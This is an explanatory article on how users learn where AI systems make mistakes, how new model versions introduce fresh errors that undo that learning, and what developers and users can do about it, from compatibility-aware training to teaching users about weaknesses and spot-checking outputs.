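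But the survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, and the groups that answered may not have been alike. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow recruits volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026, Stack Overflow received 30,903 responses, down from 49,009 the year before, and it changed the wording of the question about AI use. Small changes between years could therefore come from a change in who answered or in what the survey asked.

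The 2025 survey also found that developers with long careers were especially doubtful, with 20% of them "highly" distrusting AI. The survey recorded years of writing software, not years of using AI, so this result doesn't show that familiarity with AI lowers trust. A developer with 20 years of experience may be new to AI assistants. Programming experience makes it easier to notice faulty code, but that is different from knowing where a particular assistant tends to produce it.

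These surveys measure trust but can't show whether it became better or worse calibrated. A fall from 40% to 29% would be an improvement if developers had been trusting the tools with work the tools often got wrong, and a loss if developers now reject good code. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow the same users for months, record which outputs were wrong and note every change of model. Researchers could do this in the cruise-control experiments because the drivers used one unchanging system with known limits. Companies that run coding agents already have records of what users approved and interrupted, but would still have to find out which of those decisions were right.

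## Does what people have learned survive a new version?

People who learn where an AI system fails are learning about one version of it. A new version can improve at one task and get worse at another overnight, even though its name and interface stay the same. A colleague's habits change slowly, and learning a new skill doesn't usually make a colleague worse at an old one.

In ordinary software, programmers can often change one part and test that the others still work. This is harder with a trained model, because the same internal numbers contribute to many different answers. Training a new version changes those numbers and may change which cases the model gets wrong, even in areas nobody meant to alter. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), which studied programs that classify text, found that new versions commonly failed on cases the old version had got right, even when the training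 process had barely changed.

### How a better assistant can earn its user less

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, asked how well an update fits what its users already know. *Update compatibility* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

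A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors.

In the opening example, the user gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user knows which 20 it gets wrong. The user accepts only the right answers and earns 320 cents. The new version is right on 90 cases, but the user still accepts and rejects answers by the old rule.

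| Where the new version's 10 errors fall | Compatibility | Earnings just after the update | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 20 old errors | 80/80 = 1 | 320 cents | 360 cents |
| 5 among the old errors, 5 elsewhere | 75/80 = 0.94 | 220 cents | 360 cents |
| All where the user had learned to accept | 70/80 = 0.875 | 120 cents | 360 cents |

In the last row, the experienced user accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and so earns 280 − 160 = 120 cents just after the update. Someone who had never learned anything about the assistant and accepted every answer would earn more, going from 0 cents before the update to 200 after it.

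A user who finds the new version's ten new errors and stops accepting those answers earns 280 cents. To earn 360, the user must also learn that the new version is right on the 20 cases the old one got wrong. That may take longer, because the user does those tasks alone and has no reason to look at the assistant's answers.

The change pays off only if the new version stays in use long enough. Compared with the old version, the user loses 200 cents per 100 cases before relearning and gains 40 cents per 100 afterwards. If relearning takes 50 cases, the user loses 100 cents and needs another 250 cases to make it up.

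### An update halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game like the one with Marvin. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of the study, describes the set-up. Each player completed 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced the assistant, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. For some players the new assistant kept the old error boundary, and for others it made new kinds of errors.

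Players' results improved after the compatible update but got worse after the incompatible one, even though it made the assistant more accurate. Their results later stabilized again as they adjusted.

The experiment shows that a gain of five percentage points in accuracy can be too small to make up for the disruption a new version causes. It doesn't show how long the disruption would last in ordinary work. The players worked on one simple task and got quick feedback, and a user who rarely learns of errors would presumably adjust more slowly.

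### Training a new version not to make new errors

Developers can make compatibility part of the training itself. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new objective = *L* + λ × *D*

*L* is the ordinary loss on all cases. *D* is the new version's loss on only the cases that the old version got right, so it adds a penalty for new errors. The weight λ sets the size of that penalty. Training is ordinary when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 a new error counts twice as much as an error on a case that the old version also got wrong.

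Suppose, for simplicity, that loss is just the number of errors. Candidate A makes 10 errors, all new, and candidate B makes 14, all of which the old version also made. A scores 10 + 10λ and B scores 14, so training favours B when λ is above 0.4. In the example above, the user would earn 320 cents with B at first and 344 after relearning, compared with 120 and then 360 with A.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, training on more data made the classifiers more accurate, but compatibility was often surprisingly low. Varying λ let the researchers trade accuracy against compatibility, and some of the resulting updates were more compatible and still accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by fitting the objective to individual users, since a doctor who treats only children doesn't need compatibility on adults. In one of its tests, the average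 effect of eight variants of this idea ranged from making the trade-off 6% worse to making it 10% better, and results varied widely between users.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to language models. Developers often fit a general model to one task, such as summarising conversations, by training a small add-on called an adapter. When training the adapter for the new version, the researchers pushed the adapted model towards the new version's behaviour on tokens it predicted correctly and towards the old version's on tokens it got wrong. This reduced the number of newly wrong answers by up to 40%, for example when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. The method needs training examples for the task, so it is harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

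Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that where a new version can't give the right answer, it should make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have found ways to cope with it. Bansal's measure doesn't account for this. If an invoice program used to misread a handwritten 7 as a 1, a bookkeeper may have learned to double-check every 1. If the new version misreads the same 7 as a 9, its accuracy and compatibility are unchanged, but checking the 1s no longer catches the error.

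### How often do versions change?

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list these changes to ChatGPT within about nine weeks in early 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 10 | GPT-5.2 Thinking spends less time reasoning |
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured in tone |
| February 13 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and several other models disappear from ChatGPT |
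| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary caveats |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking arrives |
| March 11 | GPT-5.1 disappears, and conversations begun with it continue on newer models |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant changes its tone in follow-ups |

Some of these changes affected what users could learn even though the model's name stayed the same. In January, OpenAI reduced reasoning time on two settings on purpose and on a third, "Extended", by accident, which it restored on February 4. Less reasoning can change which questions a model gets wrong, so people who had chosen "Extended" for difficult work may have faced a different pattern of errors for over three weeks without knowing it. If a change makes the model give fewer caveats, users who treated the absence of a caveat as a good sign would also have to relearn what it meant.

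The pace of releases didn't slow later in the year. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, lists GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

Developers who build on these models can usually keep a version for longer than ChatGPT's users can. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and says that Claude Fable 5.2 will remain available until at least November 9, 2027. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its identifier, September 29, 2025.

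That is plenty of time to form an overall impression of a model, but not always enough to learn its weak spots. In the earlier example of a model that makes mistakes on 4% of contracts and 2% of letters, a user had to check about 1,140 of each to have a good chance of noticing the difference. At 20 of each per week, this takes 57 weeks, nearly the whole life of Sonnet 4.5.

### How many right answers do new language models lose?

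*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. "Lost" is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong, which equals 1 minus compatibility.

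| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

The losses on MMLU-Pro probably overstate the effect on users. The models had to answer without working through the questions first and were right less than half the time, so some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. The losses were much smaller where the old version was already good. Qwen2.5 solved about 90% of the GSM8K problems, and its successor got only 31 of those wrong.

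The 2.6% understates the importance of those 31 problems. The figures imply that Qwen3 failed roughly 80 GSM8K problems in all, so well over a third of its errors were on problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. A user who knew every one of Qwen2.5's errors would not have expected those new errors.

On MMLU-Pro, the old version had tended to be less sure of the answers that were lost. In a random pair of one lost and one kept answer, it had been less confident in the lost one 74% to 84% of the time. On the programming test HumanEval, the figure was 44% to 64%, which is not reliably better than chance. Sheng and Lu also tried keeping the old version and sending it the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to go wrong. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, because the old version also failed on requests that the new one would have got right.

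Commercial models vary even more. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a text answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of the texts correctly, so GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of those wrong.

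When different instructions broke the grading into separate questions, GPT-5 Mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o Mini but still got wrong about a quarter of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong only about 5% of what Gemini 3.7 Flash had got right. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months.

A grade that was off by one counted as wrong in this study, and human graders can disagree, so a lost answer was not always a serious mistake. Some answers might also have changed if the same version had run twice. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but they don't report how many individual grades changed.

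### What users do when a familiar model disappears

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their posts from nine days that month. In about 13% of the posts, users described depending on GPT-4o for work. Some of them had learned its quirks, worked out how to phrase requests and built routines around its output. They felt that the change had wasted this effort. In 27% of the posts, users expressed emotional attachment to the model.

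The protest shows that some people value what they have learned about a model, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge concerned the model's errors. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and users who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to join in. Many of the protesters objected to having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which analysed a much larger set of posts, also found complaints about short notice, the pace of retirements and the replacements.

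OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to Roya News' *ChatGPT decides to retire older models* (2026), OpenAI said that fewer than 0.1% of users still used it daily. This low figure doesn't show that switching was easy. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and people who stayed with the newer model may have spent weeks learning how it behaved.

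### Do fewer errors make up for lost familiarity?

New versions probably do less harm than the worked example suggests, for two reasons. The first is that versions share many of their errors. Qwen3 got about 44% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so if its errors were unrelated to Qwen2.5's, it would also have got about 44% right among the questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. It got 71% of those right. The tests on easy questions showed that even models from different makers tend to fail on the same questions. A broad rule, such as checking whenever a model counts objects in a photograph, may therefore stay useful through several versions and even a change of maker, while a narrow rule about one kind of invoice is more likely to stop working.

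The other reason is that the new version makes fewer errors for the user to miss. With the payoffs above, each new error among the answers that the user accepts costs 20 cents, 4 for the lost gain and 16 for the penalty. Perfect knowledge of the old version earned the user 320 cents per 100 cases. If the new version is right on 98 cases instead of 90 and both of its errors are new, the user earns 280 cents just after the update and 392 after relearning. The user then needs about 56 cases after relearning to make up the loss from every 100 cases before it, compared with 500 for the 90% version. A user who dropped the old rule and accepted every answer would earn 360 cents at once, which is also more than the old version earned.

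This second argument is strong for work in which errors do little harm and the new version is much better. It fails where one error can be disastrous, like the deleted database in the opening example. It also depends on accuracy rising on the user's own task, and Yu and colleagues found no consistent improvement from one version to the next on the task they studied.

Users can't easily tell beforehand which kind of update they are getting. Yu and colleagues suggest that small updates within one generation can be more stable than large ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fits that pattern. But Mistral's update from v0.2 to v0.3 also looks small. On a harder set of mathematics problems that Sheng and Lu used, v0.3 was 1.8 points more accurate than v0.2 but got 55% of the problems that v0.2 had answered correctly wrong.

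## What makes an AI's errors easier to anticipate, and at what cost?

Learning a system's error pattern through use is slow, and a new version can make that knowledge out of date. Developers and employers can spare users some of this learning. Schneier and Sanders propose research into engineering language models that make more human-like mistakes, which would let people rely on what they already know about human error. They also propose research into safeguards designed to catch the unfamiliar mistakes that models make now. A third option is to teach people where a system fails.

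### Training models to make more human mistakes

Training usually treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose a photograph shows a husky. One classifier gives "husky" a probability of 60% and "malamute", a similar dog, 40%. Another gives "husky" 60% and "cat" 40%. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it is −ln(0.6) = 0.51 for both. To discourage the stranger mistake, developers can add a penalty, much as they can penalise new errors in an update:

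new loss = −ln(probability of the right answer) + sum of (probability × cost) over all wrong answers

If the penalty is 1 for mistaking a husky for a malamute and 5 for mistaking it for a cat, the loss is 0.51 + 0.4 = 0.91 for the first classifier and 0.51 + 2 = 2.51 for the second. Training then discourages the second mistake much more strongly than the first.

A chatbot's answers are open-ended, so developers can't set a penalty for each one in advance. Schneier and Sanders suggest adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Mistakes that people find less intelligible would get a larger penalty. But raters can only penalise mistakes they notice, so this training could remove absurd errors and leave plausible ones, which are harder for users to spot.

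Researchers have tried similar penalties on image classifiers. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) found that two simple changes to the loss worked better than the few recent methods for making mistakes less severe, but that developers had to balance severity against accuracy. The average severity of mistakes can also fall just because a classifier makes more mild ones. Suppose it makes 10 mild mistakes with a severity of 1 and 10 severe ones with a severity of 5, an average of 3. If a new version makes 40 mild mistakes and the same 10 severe ones, the average falls to 1.8, even though the classifier makes 30 more mistakes. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some methods had lowered severity largely in this way. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) found the same problem, but on one set of images its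 own method had the lowest severity without making many more mistakes than ordinary training.

Developers can also correct a classifier's answers afterwards. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) describes two small added programs that use the probabilities a classifier gives to each possible answer. The first estimates whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If so, the second estimates whether the error is serious, such as mistaking a cat for a dog or a malignant growth for a harmless one. If both find a problem, the system switches to the most probable answer in the opposite group, such as dogs instead of cats. This adds less than 2% to the time per image.

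| Images | Serious errors before | Serious errors after | Milder errors before | Milder errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 | 1,702 | 2,437 | 2,435 |
| Skin growths | 220 | 145 | 94 | 105 |
| Prostate tissue | 191 | 167 | 479 | 487 |

On the skin images, the whole improvement came from the classifier calling fewer harmless growths malignant, which cut those errors from 153 to 75. The number of malignant growths it called harmless rose from 67 to 70, so the result is less reassuring than the overall improvement suggests. On the prostate images, however, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

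Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call the serious errors "non-human", but they acknowledge that people make some of the skin errors too. A less severe mistake isn't necessarily more human, and only a comparison with people's answers can show whether it is. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes measures for this comparison and suggests that developers could add them to the training loss. Some models come closer to human errors without any such term. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), the picture generator Imagen had the most human-like errors of the models tested, although it wasn't trained to classify pictures. Its errors still matched people's much less closely than two people's errors match each other.

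### Errors that the reviewer would also make

Making an AI's errors more human makes them harder for a human reviewer to catch. Suppose an AI and its reviewer each get 10 of 100 cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about one case, and the reviewer can catch the AI's other nine mistakes. If they share five errors, the reviewer can catch only the other five. Two people naming silhouettes shared about half their errors, so a reviewer could catch only about half the mistakes of a model that erred just like a colleague.

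But the reviewer also has to know which answer to trust. With one shared error, the AI and the reviewer disagree on 18 cases, and each is right on nine. A reviewer who always keeps their own answer still makes ten errors, as does one who always accepts the AI's. But if eight of the AI's nine separate errors are on handwritten invoices, which this reviewer always reads correctly, the reviewer can trust their own reading of those and the AI's reading of printed ones, and make only two errors. A reviewer can gain more when the two sets of errors differ more, but they need to predict the errors to get most of that gain. They need less prediction when a wrong answer is obvious, such as a misspelt name.

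*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured the potential gain from knowing whether to believe people or a model on judgements about AI safety. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% to 79% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 87%, so people and the model shared many errors. The errors of two AI models were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of people and a model (0.41), and choosing perfectly between the two models would have given only 74.9% accuracy.

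Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know exactly how good an AI's predictions are, as with any new model. They prove that if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, a cautious way of combining the two predictions is sure to help, provided that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum link to the truth. If the two tend to err in the same direction, their rule is sure to help only when

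shared error < AI's minimum link to the truth × share of the person's variation that is noise

The shared error and the link to the truth are both covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. Suppose the link is at least 0.5. If 40% of the variation in a person's judgements is noise, the shared error must be below 0.20, and for an expert with only 10% noise, it must be below 0.05. An AI that makes the same errors as experts is therefore least likely to help them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that an AI useful to beginners may add almost nothing to what an expert already knows.

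Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people and by GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on future events is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. They tried to reduce the overlap with different instructions, such as telling the model to correct likely human errors. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 cases, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. This raised the mean squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined human and AI forecasts fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. An assistant that is less accurate on its own can therefore be slightly more useful to work with if its errors differ from people's.

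### When can people have both?

One model usually can't be the best possible at both agreeing with people and making up for their mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves this for cases where the two aims require different models and people are sometimes wrong. It also shows that a small improvement in agreement can make a model disproportionately worse at making up for people's mistakes. It proposes combining models so that the system can agree with people in some cases and complement them in others.

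Errors can be predictable without resembling human ones. If a program always misreads handwritten sevens, its errors are easy to anticipate once someone has noticed the problem, and a bookkeeper who reads sevens without trouble can catch every one. Errors are easiest for a reviewer to catch when they follow a noticeable rule and occur in tasks the reviewer does well.

An AI can also make familiar kinds of errors in cases where people wouldn't expect them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on distorted pictures. With one type of distortion, people and models tended to get different pictures wrong, with relatively little overlap, but when both got a picture wrong, their answers were exceptionally similar. A reviewer could catch many such errors and understand how they came about.

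Errors that people and AI systems share also matter less when a procedure checks the work. If a program enters €50 instead of €500, double-entry bookkeeping reveals the difference even if the reviewer might have made the same mistake. Making an AI's errors more humanlike is therefore a sensible aim where good safeguards against human error already exist, but it may do more harm than good where one person's judgement is the only safeguard.

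### Telling people where a system fails

A developer who has found a weakness can describe it to users. Fixing it would be better, but Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that fixing one problem in a trained model often causes others, and that the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. They recommend short descriptions that cover common or serious failures and help people decide what to do instead.

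They tested such descriptions with 225 people, divided among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Within each task, some people worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and some had the AI and descriptions of its weaknesses. Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one category where it was weak and one of five in another. In the reviews task, these categories were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When a case from either category came up, people with the descriptions saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

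People with descriptions did better than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and about 8 on birds. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate, the difference was not significant. The gain over people who had the AI without descriptions was not significant in any task, but each task had only about 25 people per group.

The descriptions also didn't always work as intended. In the bird task, people with only the AI did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, and the descriptions made up for this. In the reviews task, the descriptions made no significant difference on either group of reviews where the AI was weak. When an AI choosing between two answers is right only one time in five, choosing the opposite answer is right four times in five, but participants didn't do this often enough. People with descriptions did better on reviews mainly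 because they relied more on the AI for the ordinary cases. Knowing where an AI is weak may give people more confidence in it elsewhere, though participants' ratings of trust in the AI didn't change significantly.

This form of teaching was easy because the message appeared when people needed it, so they didn't have to recognise risky cases themselves. Some participants in Stringham and colleagues' study got that step wrong by applying descriptions to unrelated questions.

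Stringham and colleagues tried to explain why an earlier attempt, led by Hussein Mozannar in 2023, had failed to improve people's results when they answered test questions with GPT-3.5-turbo. One of the two likely reasons they found was that the automatic method for finding the model's weaknesses often described them poorly. Its descriptions scored at most 3.25 against known weaknesses, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Giving a stronger language model the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked better, scoring up to 4.5.

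The other reason was that success was measured by whether people's answers improved. Someone may learn that a model is bad at statistics but be no better at statistics themselves, so their answers don't improve. In Stringham and colleagues' own test, which measured only whether people would use the model, teaching had a large effect (0.88 standard deviations). However, the test had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

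The main drawback of describing an AI's weaknesses to users is that someone has to find them and test for them again with each new version. Users benefit from the descriptions at once, whereas each user would have to see many errors to learn the same things through use. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a new model could come with updated descriptions.

### Teaching with selected examples

People may remember an AI's weakness better if they work it out from examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that a person judges a new case by recalling similar ones. Their program picks teaching examples one at a time, each time adding the one that would most improve the person's decisions about when to use the AI if this assumption holds. It also chooses how widely each lesson should apply, for instance to all questions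 about musicians or only to some.

They tested this with questions about short passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. In the teaching stage, participants answered nine questions and saw the right answer and the AI's answer after each one. They then saw two more examples and the most typical words of the topic, and wrote down a rule. In the test, participants could answer each of 15 new questions themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Their rules stayed on the screen.

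The scores measure how closely an answer's words match the right answer, up to 100. The AI alone scored 46.7.

| Group | Overall | When answering themselves | When letting the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, but could see the AI's answer (50 people) | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Teaching (50 people) | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught, wrote accurate rules (25 of the 50) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
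| Taught, wrote inaccurate rules (25 of the 50) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Teaching hardly changed the overall score, but the comparison group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding. Half of the taught group wrote accurate rules, and the other half wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. People with accurate rules scored about nine points higher, but part of that difference may be because they were more careful or already better at the task.

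Even people with accurate rules often didn't follow them. Since the AI was either always right or always wrong on a topic, someone who applied the rules perfectly would have scored about 100 when letting the AI answer, but these people scored 53.4. They seem to have learned more about when to answer for themselves than about when to rely on the AI.

Examples did even less in a study of people without medical training. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin growths. Each assessment included a score for the risk of melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned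 that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limitation had an inconsistent effect on people's ratings of individual predictions and no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. On average, the introduction explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the 15 cases they happened to see explained about 31%. Part of the 31% comes from how the researchers measured that match. If everyone gave every prediction 70% trust, their trust would still appear to match the AI's performance better when more of their 15 cases were ones the AI got about 70% right.

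Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. The warning also gave them little to act on, since knowing that blurring can change a prediction doesn't help anyone identify which of the 15 pictures the AI got wrong. The study mostly tested the effect of telling people about a limitation rather than teaching them an error pattern. Similarly, presenting an AI as a black box may discourage people from treating it like a person, but it doesn't show them where the AI fails.

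### Practising with failures

Instructors can also let people experience failures in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using a version of the spacecraft simulation described earlier. They warned all 24 engineering students that the automated aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, half of the students also saw it twice fail to give an alarm when something had broken. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

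| What the aid did | Students who made the error: warning only | Students who made the error: warning and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% | 18% |
| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% | 18% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experience made a large difference, but a warning alone did little. Most of the others learned the same lesson after a single miss during the test. Learning this way is fine when the miss is harmless, but the damage can otherwise be severe.

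But what students learned applied only to missed alarms. Those who had practised looked at the instruments more often when no alarm was on (19 times a minute, compared with 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms. The groups were small, but the two experiments support each other.

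This is encouraging because people can distrust one function of a system without distrusting everything it does. But it also means training has to cover every important kind of failure, which is feasible for an aid with two functions but hard for a chatbot that people use for hundreds of tasks.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. But the experiments suggest that training can make such errors much less common, even if it doesn't eliminate them.

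### Checks that need little prediction

Some checks work even if nobody knows where the errors are. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. People would get annoyed at being questioned this way, but a machine doesn't get tired or frustrated.

A user can take the majority answer or treat any disagreement among the answers as a reason to check. The table shows how both approaches perform with three wordings, assuming that a question has only two plausible answers and that each wording is equally likely to produce an error, independently of the others.

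| Chance that one answer is wrong | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong, with no warning | Answers disagree, so the user must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 63% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Checking every disagreement catches far more errors than taking the majority answer, but it takes much more work. Neither method helps if the model gets the question wrong however the user words it. Repeating the exact wording is a weaker test for the best models, since GPT-6.2 Astra almost always repeated its mistakes on easy questions. Rewording looks more promising, because when strong models failed any question in a family of near copies, they usually failed only one.

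Asking a question in three wordings costs about three times as much in fees as asking it once, and someone has to write the variants and compare the answers. Comparing numbers is easy, but comparing three summaries of a contract may take longer than checking one of them against the contract. A user can also ask a different model, but two models' errors tend to overlap more than a model's and a person's, so agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Asking a model to check its own work is simpler and sometimes helps, but Schneier and Sanders warn that models can produce plausible, made-up explanations for their mistakes.

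Another method is to check a fixed share of the output at random. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month, of which 20 contain an error. Each error costs €50 if nobody catches it, and each check costs €2. Checking 100 invoices at random costs €200 and finds two errors on average, which saves €100, so as a way of catching errors it loses €100 a month.

Random checks can still pay for themselves by showing the company where errors occur. Suppose that 16 of the 20 errors each month are on the 100 handwritten invoices. After ten months of random checks, the company will have found about 20 errors, about 16 of them on handwritten invoices. It can then check every handwritten invoice instead, which also costs €200 a month but saves €800. A random sample gives a fair picture of where the errors are, unlike checking only the invoices that look odd.

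The company should still check some printed invoices at random, because a new version of the program might start misreading them. How much it learns depends mostly on the number of invoices it checks rather than their share of the total. A random check of 300 invoices estimates the error rate almost as precisely for a batch of 300,000 as for one of 3,000, so a large company can check a much smaller share than a small one.

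Random checks offer little protection when a single missed error would be ruinous. Schneier and Sanders recommend letting AI systems make decisions only in uses that suit their abilities, with the possible consequences of mistakes in mind. For example, a company might let an agent read a database but not delete anything from it. The company then doesn't need to predict when the agent would delete the wrong data, but employees have to do all the deleting.
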